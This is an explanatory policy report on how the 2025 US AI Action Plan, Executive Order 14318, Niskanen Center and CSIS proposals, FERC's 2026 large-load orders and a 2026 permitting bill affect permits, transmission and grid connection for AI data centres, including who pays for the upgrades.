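The Action Plan removed only some of the obstacles. The plan and the executive order that came with it mostly targeted federal environmental review, but states control most permits for power lines, and utilities and grid operators control grid connections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, took the biggest federal step on connections in June 2026. Congress didn't finish work on a broader permitting bill until December 2026.

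In November 2025, the Niskanen Center and two experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, submitted joint comments to the Energy Department on power for data centres. The comments cite the Action Plan, which came out four months earlier.

### What a data centre needs before it can run

A report by Anthropic covers permits, new transmission lines and grid connection separately, and each can delay a project on its own.

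The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. A data centre on private land may avoid this review, but NEPA generally applies if the developer needs a federal permit, federal land or substantial federal money. A full review can take years. An agency can skip the detailed review if the decision falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. NEPA does not itself limit pollution, but the developer may also need permits under laws that do, such as the Clean Air Act.

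The site may then need new power lines. Many states require a utility to show that the public needs a line before building it. New transmission usually takes 10 to 12 years to plan, permit and build, according to *RFI Response* (Reed 2025), the joint comments with CSIS.

Finally, the data centre has to connect to the grid. The utility or grid operator studies whether the existing system can serve it, which upgrades are needed and who pays for them. New power plants go through a similar process and start operating three to four years after the connection request. Data centres need power in two to three years, so a developer with every environmental permit may still have to wait for electricity.

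| Step | Who mostly decides | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Federal agencies | Categorical exclusions, FAST-41, Executive Order 14318 |
| Permits for power lines | States, plus federal agencies on federal land | Putting new wires on existing lines, simpler state procedures |
| Connection to the grid | Utilities and grid operators, under federal and state rules | FERC's 2026 orders, data centres that can cut their demand |

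Even a project that clears all three steps needs equipment, and faster permits don't relieve equipment shortages. IFP noted that GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

### What the plan and the order did

In January, before Trump took office, the Biden White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of problems with power and permitting. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure the day it was published. Trump's order revoked Biden's but kept the goal of building quickly.

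The plan, as ETO reproduces it, asks agencies to create new categorical exclusions for data centres and to adopt those that other agencies already have. It would also expand FAST-41, a process from a 2015 transport law, to all eligible data centres and their energy projects. Under FAST-41, a federal council coordinates the agencies involved and publishes a timetable, which makes delays easier to see, but the process doesn't exempt a project from any law.

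Other measures would make federal land available for data centres and their power plants, loosen rules under the clean air and clean water laws, and use AI to speed up reviews. The plan also suggests a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let developers start work without notifying the government first. But leasing federal land is a federal decision, so it can trigger a NEPA review that a private site might avoid.

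Executive Order 14318, published as the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), turned much of this into instructions. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power for AI. Such a project, or one that supplies it with things like power lines, turbines or chips, qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

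- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 MW of demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy has designated it

The last test gives officials a lot of discretion. Every data centre project by definition needs more than 100 MW, so the tests matter mainly for suppliers.

The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help. It also directed them to presume that they don't control a project if federal aid covers less than half of its costs, in which case the aid alone doesn't trigger NEPA. This could matter more than the new exclusions, because it can take a subsidised project out of NEPA altogether.

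The plan was much vaguer about the grid. It called for keeping existing power plants open, getting more out of existing lines, connecting reliable power sources faster and reforming power markets, but it assigned none of this to an agency and set no deadlines. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan overlooks industry's looming power crisis* (2025) said the plan contained no new proposals to relieve the main near-term constraints on power. That criticism is fair to the grid section but too harsh on the permitting measures, which could help a project stuck in federal review.

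### What Niskanen and CSIS proposed

The Energy Department had asked how to get power to large users faster. Its request emphasised very large projects, including those with at least 3 gigawatts of generation, according to a summary on Mondaq. Liza Reed of the Niskanen Center, with Joseph Majkut and Leslie Abrahams of CSIS, mostly recommended improvements to existing equipment, paid for through existing programmes.

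The Niskanen Center's first proposal was reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on an existing line with modern ones that can carry more current without sagging too far. The utility can often keep the same towers and land, which avoids most of the delay in getting permission for a new route.

Reed and the CSIS experts show the need for new power supply by citing a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast, which they say has data centres adding as much as 74 to 132 GW of demand by 2028. In the laboratory's report, that range is the total demand from all data centres, including existing ones, so the increase would be smaller.

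Reconductoring won't quadruple grid capacity by 2035, although the Niskanen Center's comments cite an estimate that it could. The comments also report that Idaho National Laboratory considered only about 20% of existing circuit miles to be candidates. If new wires doubled the capacity of every one of those lines, the grid would gain roughly a fifth. The estimate makes more sense as a comparison of how much capacity the country could add with and without reconductoring. Reconductoring is still attractive because it is quick.

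The Niskanen Center reviewed ten states where experts expect data centres' demand to grow most. Nine already have simpler procedures for at least some reconductoring, and the tenth, Georgia, has no statewide permitting for transmission. The Energy Department has also had a categorical exclusion for reconductoring since 2024. Yet utilities often don't use these options, which the Center blames on the way states regulate their profits. A utility typically earns a return on what it invests, so it has less reason to choose a cheap upgrade over an expensive new line. More permitting reform won't change that, so the Center asks for grants, cheap loans and meetings with state regulators.

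The second proposal concerns high-voltage direct current (HVDC). Most of the grid uses alternating current, but direct current loses less power over long distances and can link grids that aren't synchronised. The contiguous United States has three such grids: Eastern, Western and Texas. "Back-to-back" stations at nine places along their borders convert alternating current to direct current and back again, so that power can cross.

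Together these stations can transfer only about 2 GW, and all are at least 20 years old. A national laboratory study found that upgrades could add 6.7 GW between the Eastern and Western grids. That is almost a fifth of the additional 35 GW of transfer capacity between regions that the country needs, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. But the upgrades would only move electricity, not generate it, so a region could import power during a heatwave only if its neighbour had some to spare.

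The third proposal was for data centres to reduce their demand when the grid is under strain, by delaying computing work or using their own generators. The grid could then serve more data centres without adding capacity for the hour of highest demand each year. The Niskanen Center acknowledges that this is largely theoretical so far, apart from pilot projects. It suggests that federal cloud contracts, worth $16.5 billion in 2023, could favour or even require flexible data centres. Pahlka and Greenway complain about this kind of extra contract condition, though the Center says that someone should first assess what compliance would cost agencies.

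### Where the plan and the Center differ

The plan and the Niskanen Center agree most about existing transmission lines. The plan calls for line upgrades that carry more electricity "along existing routes", which describes reconductoring, and for ways to help large users manage their demand. The two differ most over new long-distance lines. In its December 2025 summary, *Niskanen comments on Department of Energy's Speed to Power RFI*, the Center said any federal effort must include longer-term investment such as new transmission. The plan discusses growing the grid only in general terms. Christina Hayes, who runs the advocacy group Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, welcomed the plan's short-term measures but said they would not work without a long-term transmission backbone.

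The administration's other decisions also raise doubts about its commitment to such lines. S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025) reported that, on the day the Action Plan came out, the Energy Department cancelled a loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a planned HVDC line to carry power east from Kansas.

The plan and the joint comments also differ on energy sources. The plan favours "dispatchable" power, which operators can turn on when they need it, along with geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. The executive order's list of power equipment covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* noted that the plan doesn't mention wind or solar, although wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of new generation in 2024. The joint comments propose helping states approve large-scale generation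 and storage without favouring one source, and they note that big technology companies are buying everything from gas with carbon capture to solar and batteries.

The plan has a reason to favour other power sources over solar, because data centres also run at night. But new nuclear plants take years to build and gas turbines are scarce, so if the goal is speed, it makes little sense to leave out the sources that companies can build fastest.

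The third difference is over Congress. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, supported the plan's permitting steps but warned that executive power could achieve only so much. The joint comments recommend that Congress increase grid funding and explicitly allow transmission on government land. They also recommend changes to a programme in which the Energy Department commits to buy space on new lines, including a higher limit on those commitments and a NEPA exemption for the programme's loans. The executive order may already exempt some of those loans from review, but a later president could revoke the order.

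### Is less environmental review a good trade?

FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described the plan as eroding environmental protections. The usual reply is that reviews delay projects the country needs. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, blames old NEPA rules for major delays in energy production in its *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Clean energy developers make a similar argument, since a slow review can block a solar farm or the line that connects it as easily as a gas plant.

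The reply is strongest for categorical exclusions, if agencies use them only for minor actions. A long review of reconductoring, for example, would find little because the line already exists. The reply is weaker for a large data centre with its own gas turbines, and it doesn't answer the objection to loosening clean air and water rules. A shorter study need not make a project dirtier, but relaxing a pollution limit may mean dirtier air for people nearby, so it needs a justification beyond reducing delay.

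### FERC's decision on large users

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to either justify within 60 days their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, or propose better ones in that time. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* quotes FERC's estimate that the orders will affect 200 million Americans.

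The orders cover users that need at least 50 MW, half the threshold in Trump's order, and connect to lines above 69 kilovolts. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* explains that FERC thought a connection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days, but some operators' studies often take about nine months. Operators would have to consider technologies that get more out of existing lines, and justify choosing conventional upgrades instead. They would also have to offer new services to users that can limit their demand when the grid is strained, and speed up studies of power plants that serve a nearby data centre.

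FERC's orders are close to what Niskanen and CSIS wanted on flexibility, and they fit the plan's grid goals. But the plan deserves only part of the credit. FERC acted after Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it in October 2025 to consider a national rule. It instead issued separate orders for each region and declined to claim new authority over how large users connect, after state regulators objected.

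The orders started a process that was still under way in late 2026. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, matters most because it expects 30 GW of new demand by 2030. On 9 October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan, which would have at times cut power to large users that hadn't brought enough new generation to match their demand. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on states' authority and might be discriminatory.

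Grid operators answered the June orders in November with five sets of reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than FERC's 60 to 90 days, though it would also cover new generation.

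### Who pays for the upgrades?

A utility might build lines for a data centre that never opens or uses less power than promised, and then recover the cost from its other customers. The Niskanen Center criticised the Energy Department for ignoring the cost to ratepayers and taxpayers. It also warned that rushing to meet forecasts could put money in the wrong places if technology changes how much power data centres need, or where they need it.

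FERC responded by making large users commit to a minimum payment towards the transmission system, backed by financial security, so that other customers shouldn't have to pay for a data centre's upgrades if it isn't built. But in July, Howland (2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*) reported that consumer advocates from five states had told FERC its PJM order failed to settle how to divide the cost of wider network upgrades. The Energy Department has since pressed PJM to track whether projects are late, smaller than planned or cancelled, so that it can charge the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

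FERC's payments reduce the risk from cancelled projects, but they can't guarantee lower household bills. States set retail rates, so they have to stop utilities from passing data centres' costs on to homes. A shortage of power can also raise prices for everyone, even if each data centre pays for its own wires.

### Congress acts

The 2026 permitting bill would make some changes that the plan could not make by executive action. Four senators, two from each party, announced a deal on the bill on 30 September. Daly (2026), in *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*, describes it as a significant change to NEPA that would also make data centres pay for the extra electricity they use. The Senate passed the bill in November as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and sent it to Trump for his signature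 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026).

Lavelle and Gearino (2026) reported in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* that some environmentalists were sceptical of the bill, while clean energy advocates considered its reforms crucial for moving away from fossil fuels. A faster process is of little use to developers if officials can still refuse to approve their projects. Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's Democratic negotiators, wanted to know how it would stop the administration from blocking wind and solar projects, as it had repeatedly done with large wind farms.
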